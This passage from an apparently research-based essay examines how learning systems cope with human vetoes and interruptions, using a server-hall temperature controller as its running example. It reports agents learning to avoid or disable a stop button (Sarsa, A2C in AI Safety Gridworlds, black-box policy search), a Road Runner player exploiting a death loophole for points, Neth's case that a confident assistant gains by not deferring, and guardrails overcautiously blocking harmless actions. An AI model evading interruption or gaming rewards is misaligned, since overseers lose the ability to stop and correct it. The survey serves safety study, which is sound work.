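Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on one, hot or cold. People often attribute an organisation's reluctance to change to a dislike of risk, but Denrell and March suggested that it comes from the way the organisation learns. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes how someone who wrongly believes that an option is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief. By contrast, if a supervisor is too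 optimistic about a setting, the trials continue and the alarms reveal the mistake.

Allowing a few trials reduces this bias without removing it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who try an unpromising option less often instead of abandoning it. For example, suppose many halls test a setting whose true alarm rate is 5%. Each runs 20 trials. Halls with no alarms then run another 180, while the rest run only 20 more. If each hall then divides its alarms by its trials, the average estimate across the halls is 5.7%. The average is too high because the halls with early alarms mostly collected too little data to correct their estimates, while the others collected enough.

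In the server hall, it is fair to criticize the supervisor for looking only one hour ahead. Suppose the supervisor allows a fixed run of 59 trials and adopts the setting if they produce at most one alarm, the result needed to lower the probability that the setting is bad from 50% to below 5%. A good setting passes this test 67% of the time and a bad one 1.5% of the time. At the supervisor's ratio of 19 to 1, the test's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms once the hall expects to use the setting for about 2,800 hours afterwards, or just under four months. Most halls would expect to run for much longer than that.

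Looking ahead does not always solve the problem, though. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how well the product sells at each. (A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds.) The seller takes full account of what can be learned from each sale and maximises total profit, giving later profits less weight. Rothschild showed that this seller may still never find out which price is best. After bad luck with the better price, testing it again can cost more than the information is worth, so the seller is right to stop. For the same reason, a permanent veto can be the supervisor's best decision, particularly if the hall will close in three months.

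### What the vetoes leave out of the data

So far the supervisor has vetoed every trial or let some through at random. Real vetoes are likely to follow a pattern, and the log then contains data only on the cases the supervisor was comfortable with.

Suppose the warmer setting causes alarms in 2% of cool hours and 12% of hot hours, and a quarter of the hours in a year are hot. The rate over the whole year is then 4.5%. If the supervisor vetoes every trial in hot hours, the controller measures only the rate in cool hours. Its estimate will typically be within about 0.4 percentage points of 2% after 1,000 trials, and within about 0.04 after 100,000. The extra trials make the estimate more precise, but they don't measure the rate in hot hours or over the whole year. An operator who relies on the estimate in hot hours will see six times as many alarms as expected.

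If the supervisor allows a random tenth of the hot-hour trials, the controller can correct for the vetoes. A year has about 2,190 hot hours, so about 219 trials go ahead and cause about 26 alarms. Each trial represents ten hot hours, which gives an estimate of about 263 alarms for all hot hours. The cool hours add about 131. Dividing the total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 4.5%, the correct rate. This correction works only if every kind of hour has some chance of a trial and someone knows that chance. It fails if the supervisor vetoes every hot hour, because the controller then has no hot-hour results to scale up.

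The correction also fails if the supervisor acts on information that isn't in the log. For example, the supervisor might refuse trials while a pump is under repair, without anyone recording the repair. The hot-day trials that go ahead then happen only when every pump is working, so hot days look safer than they are.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty "selective labels" in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues examined it in bail decisions in 2018. A judge finds out whether a defendant would come back to court only if the judge releases that defendant. The judge may also detain someone for reasons that appear in no file, such as the defendant's manner in court. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, comparing judges can fill part of the gap, because a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, which shows whether those people come back.

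D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the problem matters for AI because the data for judging a proposed system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. In the server hall, a log from several supervisors with different limits would be more useful than one from a single supervisor, as long as the strict supervisors did not work all the hot days. If all the supervisors apply the same 5% limit, adding more of them does not close the gap.

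### An experiment with automatic vetoes

Bengio and colleagues also tested a guardrail, their term for software that vetoes dangerous actions. They aimed to guarantee safety without having to know which theory of the world is true.

The test was a game of at most 25 turns with ten possible actions. Ten yes-or-no features, visible to the agent, described each action. A hidden list determined which features were worth a point, and the agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The reward for an action was its points plus random noise. If the reward went above a threshold, the game "exploded" and ended. The researchers set that threshold near the average reward of the best action, so the actions with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion.

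On each turn, the guardrail estimated the chance that each action would cause an explosion, and blocked any action whose chance exceeded a limit, C. The researchers compared four ways of making the estimate, over 10,000 games:

| How the guardrail estimated the danger | What happened |
|---|---|
| It used the true list, which no real system would have | Almost no explosions when C was small, but many when C was 10% |
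| It averaged over all lists, weighted by their probability | No explosions when C was small. With a larger C, frequent explosions and generally less reward than with the true list |
| It took the worst case among the plausible lists | The result depended on α, which sets how plausible a list has to be. With α near 0, few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, frequent explosions |
| It used the one list with the highest product of probability and danger | Few explosions and little reward, as in the worst-case method with a low α |

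The explosions in the first row come from accumulated risk. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

With α near zero, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, even when C was fairly large. If it rejected all ten, the game ended, so some of its safety came from ending the game. This happened even though learning was easier in the game than it is in the server hall. Because actions shared features, the reward from a permitted action also gave evidence about the blocked ones, so E was greater than zero.

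In the server hall, the worst-case guardrail can reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly. With two explanations, it excludes the less likely one only when that explanation's probability falls below α. If α is 5% and C lies between the two alarm rates, the guardrail blocks the warmer setting until the chance of the bad rate is below 5%. The averaging guardrail is less strict. At even odds it estimates an alarm rate of 6%, so with C at 5% it blocks the trial, though six trials without an alarm would be enough to lift the block. But the controller can't run those six trials either, so the averaging guardrail blocks the setting for just as long.

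The paper's mathematical guarantee is that, with high probability, the guardrail never underestimates the true danger. This still holds for a guardrail that blocks the setting forever because it assumes a 10% alarm rate. Raising α would make the guardrail less cautious, but in the experiment, guardrails with a high α usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

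Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, but in the server hall the mentor doesn't know the alarm rate either.

### What a learner can still guarantee

Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine a program that sees T cases in turn and for each one predicts yes, predicts no or abstains. An adversary can insert any number of misleading cases among the ordinary ones. A wrong prediction always counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the program only if the case was ordinary. The papers also cover censored feedback, where the program never sees the right answer to a case on which it abstained.

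In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved that a program can make the shares of mistakes and wrongful abstentions both shrink toward zero as the number of cases, T, grows, without knowing in advance what ordinary cases look like. They also proved that there is a trade-off between the two. For any number α between 0 and 1, there are problems where every program makes at least T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, up to constant factors. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found a method that achieves this trade-off when the adversary must choose its cases in advance.

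Ignoring constants, a program facing 10,000 cases could make about 100 mistakes and abstain wrongly about 100 times, or make about 10 mistakes and abstain wrongly about 1,000 times. A strict veto is closest to the extreme case, in which the program makes almost no mistakes. Yu and Blanchard's bound implies that a program whose expected number of mistakes is below 1/32 may have to abstain wrongly on at least half of the cases.

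Blanchard and colleagues get essentially the same guarantee with censored feedback as with uncensored feedback, up to constant factors, when the adversary chooses in advance. The program abstains on a shrinking share of ordinary cases, so it keeps getting enough answers to learn from.

A supervised controller is worse off than the program in these papers in several ways. The program decides for itself when to abstain, while a supervisor can veto the controller's actions. The program also learns the right answer after predicting "no", whereas a prediction that the warmer setting is bad leads to a veto and reveals nothing. The right answers in the papers follow a fixed rule, while alarms happen partly by chance. Yu and Blanchard's method shows that learning is possible, but nobody could run it on a long stream because it combines too many simpler programs, roughly one for every small set of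 cases and every way of labelling them.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gives a more practical example. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. From records of past sessions, reviewers can learn whether the agent followed an instruction in the file and whether following it did harm. They can't learn anything about an instruction that isn't in the file unless its absence causes a failure they notice. Even then, they learn how often the gap matters, but not how much the missing instruction would help.

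Liu and colleagues prove that if the records don't include the size of each instruction's benefit, then for any way of editing the file there are cases where losses keep growing in proportion to the number of sessions. If the records do include it, an editor can load the candidate instructions in batches, measure them and keep the best set. These deliberate trials take longer when people can review only a limited number of edits in each period. A vetoed temperature setting is harder to learn about than a missing instruction, because going without the setting never causes a failure and only makes the hall's electricity bill slightly higher.

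### Prohibitions and learned caution

Some actions are so dangerous that a designer may want to rule them out permanently. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, compare this with letting an agent learn what to avoid. In their model, many copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Each time, the environment rewards one of the two choices for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice continue. The learning agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each choice in each situation. It starts with some imaginary observations in favour of the rule, and the more it starts with, the more cautious it is. A prohibition is the limiting case of infinitely many imaginary observations, so no amount of experience can change the agent's behaviour.

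The case for a prohibition is strongest when a single violation can end the deployment. Brennan and colleagues consider 100 copies of an agent that each meet a situation 139 times, where people never approve of breaking the rule. If the agent starts with 10,000 imaginary observations in favour of the rule, it commits an average of 0.014 violations per copy, but the chance that no copy breaks the rule is 25%. With a prohibition, that chance is 100%. A prohibition also remains in force through later training that rewards only finishing the task. Without one, an agent that had started with no preference and then seen the rule upheld 100 times would probably break it within 12 rounds of such training.

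But a prohibition, in the paper's words, "cannot learn that it was wrong". Suppose people do want the agent to put the task first in 5% of cases. In the model, the deployment ends if one of these cases arises and no copy puts the task first. Over the same 139 occasions, a deployment of 100 copies has about a 0.1% chance of surviving under a prohibition, compared with 92% if the agent starts with no preference. Starting with 10,000 imaginary observations is about as bad as the prohibition. Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should build in a prohibition where they are sure of the rule, and otherwise let the agent learn, setting its initial caution according to how sure they are. If one violation would end the deployment and the designer is unsure of the rule, no option guarantees survival.

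A prohibition in this model and a veto in the server hall both last indefinitely, but for different reasons. Exactly one of the model's two choices succeeds, so the agents always find out which one the environment rewarded, even if they made the other. The prohibition prevents that evidence from having any effect. In the server hall, no such evidence ever arrives, so a supervisor who is only 50% sure that a setting is bad can impose a ban that lasts as long as one from a designer who is certain.

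This difference matters for a compromise that Brennan and colleagues describe for a milder version of their model, where copies that wrongly refuse a task can still survive. The agent always follows the rule while its estimate of how often people want the task done is below a threshold, and drops the rule if the estimate rises above it. This works because the agent keeps learning while it refuses. The supervisor's 5% limit is also a strict rule that can be revised, but in the server hall it has the same effect as a prohibition.

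## What a system can learn from the veto itself

A veto is an observation, because the controller sees that a person refused the action. If people refuse harmful actions more often than harmless ones, each refusal is some evidence of harm. The claim that vetoes deprive a system of observations is therefore wrong in some settings. How much the system can learn from a veto depends on what the person who issued it knows.

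### A veto from someone who knows the answer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much she would gain or lose from a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero to her.

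Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates the game with an AI assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, compares booking at once with asking Alice first. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, and Rob treats every value as equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees whenever the value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice prevents the bad bookings, which would happen 40% of the time and be worth −20 on average.

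Before Alice's veto, the booking was worth 10 on average. Afterwards, only values from −40 to 0 remain possible, with an average of −20. Rob now knows for certain that the booking would have been a mistake, without anyone having to stay at the hotel. But Rob doesn't know how big the mistake would have been, or whether Alice objects to the price or the location, and so may still propose the wrong hotel next time.

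Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a human like Alice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss, even if it assigns almost all of it to a gain. The proof assumes that Alice knows what the booking is worth to her, that she refuses exactly when that value is negative, and that asking her has no downside. The benefit disappears if refusals are unrelated to the value. The paper compares such refusals to lightning striking the robot. If lightning stopped 40% of bookings at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than booking at once, and Rob would learn nothing about the hotel from a strike.

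The supervisor in the server hall has good reasons for each veto, but the vetoes are equally likely whether the true alarm rate is 2% or 10%, so the system can't learn the rate from the vetoes themselves.

Vetoes can still teach the controller about the supervisor. Her limit depends on how the loss from a bad hour compares with the gain from a good one, and the controller may not know that ratio. If she vetoes when the chance of the bad rate is 50%, the contoller learns that the loss is larger than the gain. A veto at 17% would show that the loss is at least about five times the gain. The off-switch game is about this kind of uncertainty, where the human knows what she wants and the robot doesn't. The deadlock in the hall is about a physical fact that neither side knows.

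### When the person is mistaken or only partly informed

Real people sometimes refuse good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who mostly errs when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. She is therefore e^(u/β) times as likely to veto an action worth −u as one worth +u. If β is 10, she is 20 times as likely to veto a loss of 30 as a gain of 30, but only 1.1 times as likely to veto a loss of 1 as a gain of 1. Her veto is good evidence that an action is harmful when the stakes are large, but almost no evidence when they are small. As β grows, the ratio falls towards 1 and her vetoes become almost uninformative at any given stakes. The paper's example of an unreliable human is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not be able to switch it off.

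Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, called that formula unrealistic, along with the assumption that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Neth's criticism goes further, because it applies even when errors are rare. Suppose Rob is more confident about the hotel and puts its value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer has a chance ε of being reversed by a noisy line, a lie or self-deception, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob then does better by booking without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

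The threshold is so low because Rob starts out 90% sure. In Russell's original example, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and asking is worthwhile as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time. Neth replies that a designer can't count on the assistant having sensible starting beliefs, and that for any error rate above zero, asking is a mistake if the assistant is confident enough.

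In Neth's example, a veto can also be strong evidence without changing the best decision. At an error rate of 2%, Alice is 49 times as likely to refuse a bad booking as a good one. When she refuses, Rob goes from 90% sure that the booking is good to 84% sure that it is bad. Booking still has a positive expected value, because a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so Rob would ignore her if it could. The controller in the server hall can't ignore its supervisor, so Neth's main worry, that an AI might choose not to defer, doesn't arise there. The important question for the controller is how much evidence a refusal provides.

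That depends on what the person can see. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

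| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best arrangement, worth 7/4, is for the AI to run the older code without asking and to ask only about the newer code.

If the AI always asks, the user refuses only on version 1.0, which is exactly where the older code would have worked. A veto of the older code therefore proves that running it would have been a good idea, and an AI that took every veto as a sign of harm would draw the wrong conclusion.

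Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI already knows everything the human knows, the pair lose nothing when the AI never asks. The supervisor in the server hall has the same evidence about the alarm rate as the controller, so in this model the veto adds no information. This is a poor argument for removing the veto, because the model assumes that the human and the AI share a goal and that the AI makes the best use of what it knows, and people keep a veto largely because they doubt both.

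### How far a veto shifts the odds

Bayes' rule covers all these cases. After a veto,

odds of harm = earlier odds × (veto rate for harmful actions ÷ veto rate for harmless actions).

An approval shifts the odds by the corresponding ratio of approval rates. The table starts from even odds and uses invented veto rates.

| Harmful actions vetoed | Harmless actions vetoed | Ratio for a veto | Chance of harm after a veto | Chance of harm after an approval |
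|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | (never approves) |
| 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | no limit | 100% | 0% |

Alice is in the last row, and the supervisor in the server hall, who vetoes everything uncertain, is in the first. That supervisor vetoes 90% of harmful actions and 60% of harmless ones, so a veto multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.5, while an approval divides them by four. A cautious supervisor's vetoes are weak evidence of harm because they are so common, and here it takes four of them to outweigh one approval.

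The second row shows the same supervisor, with rates of 90% and 60%, when half of all requests expire before anyone looks at them and the software records each expiry as a veto. The ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.19, which is another reason to log refusals and expired requests separately.

Measuring the real rates is harder. Someone would have to know which of the vetoed actions were harmful, and nobody does when feedback is one-sided. Unless it is checked some other way, the ratio in the software is a guess. One way to check it is to mix in test proposals with known outcomes, such as settings that another hall has already tried, provided the supervisor can't tell which proposals are tests.

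### Ten vetoes from one person

A wrong guess about veto rates can mislead the controller when vetoes repeat. Suppose its designers assume that the supervisor vetoes 90% of harmful settings and 60% of harmless ones, and the software treats every veto as a separate piece of evidence. The supervisor knows nothing about the warmer setting and vetoes it ten times. Each veto multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5, so ten vetoes multiply them by about 58. The controller's estimated probability that the setting is harmful rises from 50% to 98%, even though the log contains no readings at that setting.

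The assumed ratio is wrong for this supervisor, whose true ratio is 1, so the chance of harm should have stayed at 50%. But the calculation would be wrong even if the rates were right. One person who looks at the same facts ten times will give the same answer each time. The first veto would justify moving to 60%, and the other nine would add almost nothing, because anyone could have predicted them from the first. Vetoes from ten supervisors could justify 98% if each had gathered their own evidence, but not if they had all read the same report.

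The false evidence also makes the deadlock harder to end. Starting from 98%, it takes 83 trials without an alarm to satisfy the supervisor, instead of 35. If the supervisor consults the controller's estimate before deciding, the estimate looks like an independent warning but reflects the supervisor's own refusals.

### Experiments on learning from interventions

In the best-known early experiment, the people with the veto were like Alice, because they decided what counted as harm. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had programs learn to play three Atari games while a person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers defined the catastrophes as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. When the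 person blocked an action, the game received a safe one instead, and the program learning to play received a penalty. A second program then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

Players with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while players without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed after 16 million frames. The player had learned to score extra points by waiting in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, and the blocker did not stop it, apparently because it had not learned from any similar examples.

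The Pong experiment shows most clearly that a system can learn from vetoes. The ordinary game has no penalty for a low paddle, so the person's decisions were the only source of the rule, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough to learn it. Collecting them took about four hours because the untrained player made so many mistakes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would have taken 110 days with a player that had already learned to avoid most of those mistakes. They also found that too much blocking interfered with the player's learning. They could set the blocker to refuse anything faintly suspicious to avoid missing a catastrophe, but they then had to relax it until the player could learn the game.

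A veto shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander. A software supervisor stopped the flight whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid being stopped kept the craft away from the ground, so the craft was no longer stopped but also no longer landed. The paper's method also keeps the craft's behaviour close to an earlier, imperfect policy that contains some information about the task, and it learned to land.

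The same thing could happen in the server hall. A controller that learns to avoid vetoes will stop proposing warm settings. The log would then show no vetoes, so a limit on vetoes would have no effect, and an auditor might mistake their absence for agreement.

Pronovost and colleagues also tested unreliable supervisors. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the method that only avoided stops landed successfully 1% of the time, compared with 62% when there was no delay. The combined method stayed at 99%, and it still landed 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made. False stops did more harm, and the combined method's success rate fell to 61% when they ended 99% of otherwise good flights. According to the paper, a missed stop only weakens the warning, while a false stop also prevents the craft from observing the rest of the flight.

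Those tests used software supervisors instead of people. In most of them, the supervisor stepped in when an action was worse than the best available one by more than a set amount. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked whether real people behave like that. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. The participants could take control of the arm whenever they liked, so their interventions were overrides.

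People reacted mainly to a lack of progress. The paper's results for predicting takeovers imply that people took over at 11.4% of the moments when the robot's action was poor by the researchers' measure, and at 6.9% of the other moments. That ratio of about 1.6 is barely higher than the 1.5 of the invented supervisor with rates of 90% and 60%, although these people could see the arm and understood the task. For moments when progress had stalled, the rates were 17.5% and 4.6%, a ratio of 3.8. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the robot's latest action was bad, and better evidence that something had been going wrong for a while. The participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their briefing told them to do that, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

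Their corrections were often poor as well. About 30% of them left the robot further from its goal than before, and 83% made slower progress than the researchers' best policy would have. The human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. These data fit poorly with two assumptions found in many earlier methods: that people intervene because the current action is bad, and that their corrections are worth copying.

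The mismatch affects which learning methods look good. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. The six methods ranked in the same order under these people as under simulated supervisors that stepped in after stalled progress, but not as under simulated supervisors that reacted to bad actions. This is a reason for caution about the success rates that Pronovost and colleagues report, although their tests with delayed stops are closer to how people behave.

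Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method treats a correction as a hint, giving the robot a small bonus for the actions people chose. It calculates this bonus separately from progress on the task so that it doesn't also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. A real two-armed robot using this method put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. With a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the corrections, it never succeeded.

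Even good interventions can't replace a system's own experience. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) built software that decides when to take over from a robot that is still learning. They point out that a reliable helper can deprive the robot of practice and hide how much it has improved, so their system reserves periods when the robot works unassisted unless a person has to step in for safety. The periods get longer after several successes in a row and shorter after a safety failure or a large deviation. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the system succeeded 90% of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.8%, compared with 84% and 54% for a system that relied on a human operator. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the reserved periods contributed.

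### What a stated reason adds

If a supervisor vetoes an action without giving a reason, the controller can't tell apart refusals that should affect it in quite different ways. Suppose the supervisor in the server hall has to give a reason for each veto.

If the reason for a veto is "Nobody knows the alarm rate", the controller's estimate should not change. The reason is still useful because it shows that proposing the same trial again is pointless without new evidence, and that such evidence could change the decision.

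If the reason is "A pump is under repair until Friday", the veto reflects this week's conditions rather than a problem with the setting, so the controller can propose the trial again on Saturday. The repair is also now on record, so anyone who reviews the trials later can see why the ones on hot days went so well.

The reason for a veto might also be that the hall next door tried the same setting and had four alarms in forty trials. That result is 29 times as likely at an alarm rate of 10% as at 2%. If the two halls are alike, it raises the controller's probability that the setting is bad from 50% to about 97%. Without the reason, the same veto, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have raised it only to 60%.

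Suppose the hall next door had one alarm in forty trials. The chance of the bad rate would be about 15%, much lower than 50% but still above a supervisor's 5% limit, so the supervisor would refuse. A controller given only the veto would raise its estimate of the setting's risk, while one also given the reason would correctly lower its estimate.

Reasons also prevent double counting. If ten refusals all cite the same forty trials, the controller should count those trials once.

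The reason a supervisor gives for a veto can be wrong, and it may sound better than the real one. Someone else can check a reason based on test results or a repair order. A bad feeling about a setting is harder to assess, but an experienced engineer's hunches may be worth something. Having the engineer judge test proposals with known answers would show how reliable those hunches are.

There is little experimental evidence on how much reasons help. Saunders and colleagues suggested adding explanations of what made an action catastrophic, in the hope that the blocker could learn from fewer examples, but they didn't test this. Garber and colleagues showed theoretically that if the human can pass on everything they have observed, the AI can make the decision alone without any loss. They also found that when communication is limited, more of it sometimes makes the best AI policy defer less often.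 An organisation that asks for reasons to help a system learn shouldn't assume that they will also make the system more willing to wait for approval.

Supervisors often know things the system doesn't. They know what they want, as Alice does, and they may have heard about a repair, a test in another building or a customer's contract that no sensor records. In those cases, a veto with a reason can settle the matter without a trial. If the supervisor has seen only the controller's own records, the only reason they can honestly give is that nobody knows, and the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

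## Interruption schedules that guarantee learning in the long run

When nobody knows how a vetoed action would turn out, a system can learn from trials of it only if some vetoes have no effect. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave the first formal account of how often vetoes must fail. They cap the chance that a stop button works, and let the cap rise towards 100% as the agent gains experience. Their schedules guarantee that the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely, however often people press the button. But in the server hall, one of these schedules would take far longer than the age of the universe to produce enough trials.

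### Trigger, cap and substitute policy

Orseau and Armstrong were mainly worried that an agent would learn to avoid interruptions. They describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips and treats the interruptions as part of the task, so it learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

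To prevent this, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, with three components. The trigger, I, is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and it equals 1 if someone has pressed the button. The cap, θ, is the chance that the agent then complies. The substitute policy determines what the agent does while it complies. The chance of an interruption at any step is θ × I, with a fresh random draw each time. In the server hall, the substitute policy would be to keep the old temperature setting, and a cap of 0.9 would mean the supervisor's button works nine times out of ten.

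An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every trigger and every substitute policy, there is some schedule on which the cap rises towards 1 and the agent still learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. The definition measures this by the gap between the agent's expected future reward and that of the best policy starting from the same situation. The strong version requires the gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only its average over time to do so.

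The cap has to rise towards 1 so that people can rely on the button. It can't start at 1 because, in the paper's words, "too frequent interruptions may prevent sufficient exploration". The server hall, where the supervisor vetoes every trial, is the extreme case.

### Trying every action infinitely often

Standard proofs that a reinforcement learner finds the best policy require it to try every action in every state infinitely often. When outcomes are random, a large finite number of tries is not enough, because an agent that gives up on an action after 20 or even 2,000 bad results may have been unlucky, and it would then stay wrong forever. The agent must also explore less and less, so that it ends up using what it has learned.

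A simple way to explore is to pick an action at random with probability ε and otherwise take the one that looks best. Orseau and Armstrong proved that two schedules for ε and θ meet both requirements. In the square-root schedule, n is the number of visits to the current state, and

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n.

The logarithmic schedule uses t, the total number of steps so far:

ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t.

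The constants c and c′ are greater than 0 and at most 1.

The square-root schedule works because exploration and non-compliance shrink slowly enough together. Suppose there are m actions and someone presses the button at every visit. The agent takes a given action at visit n with a probability of at least

(1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = cc′/(mn).

These chances add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. (The third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on.) The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, then implies that the agent takes the action infinitely often with probability 1, though the gaps between trials get longer.

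The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent can reach each state from any other. The second assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, which are the main danger of trying everything.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Enough trials will not help an agent that learns the wrong lesson from interruptions. Two classic learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in how interruptions affect what they learn. Both keep a table that scores each action in each state by estimating the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, both move the last action's score towards the reward it earned plus the discounted score of an action in the new state. Q-learning uses the best-scoring action there, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if an interruption forced it.

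Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an example with two states, where a reward's value halves with each step of delay. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. Moving back earns another 1, but an interruption in state 2 forces the agent to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and staying in state 1 is worth 1.8.

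If interruptions happen in state 2 at least half the time, moving there is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account should stay in state 1. Sarsa learns to stay, and since nobody interrupts the agent in state 1, it has learned to avoid the button. Q-learning gives moving a score of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying a score of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it keeps moving. Interruptions affect how much data Q-learning gets about each action, but not the scores it eventually reaches.

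Sarsa needs only a small fix. The paper's "Safe Sarsa" updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two newer learning algorithms on a small grid. The direct route to the goal passed through a cell where an interruption stopped the agent half the time, and a detour led to a button that disabled the interruptions. A2C, which learns from the policy it is following, came to take the detour and press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed its code to learn from the action actually taken rather than the one it had proposed. The same mistake would be easy to make in the server hall. If the log recorded "warmer setting" for hours when the supervisor had imposed the old one, the controller would attribute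 the old setting's alarm rate to the warmer one.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to any kind of change to an agent's actions. Orseau and Armstrong had been unsure whether policy search, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, could easily be made safe. The paper showed that black-box versions adapt to interruptions, which gives the agent a reason to hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch. However, an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

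Others have tried different ways to remove an agent's reason for avoiding the button. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), pressing the button moves the agent into a simulation, where it carries on as if nothing had happened while people control its real body. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues penalise an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it stops preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The paper reports that, in situations unlike those in training, these agents were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when they shut down.

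These methods would help in the server hall because a controller that is indifferent to vetoes keeps proposing the warmer setting instead of learning to stop. But someone still has to allow the trials of that setting.

### How long "eventually" can be

Suppose the hall's controller chooses between the old setting and the warmer one every hour, and currently rates the old one higher. The supervisor presses the button every hour, and the substitute policy always keeps the old setting. Both constants in the square-root schedule equal 1. At hour n, the controller explores with probability 1/√n, picks the warmer setting in half of those cases, and ignores the button with probability 1/√n. The chance that it tries the warmer setting at hour n is therefore 1/(2n).

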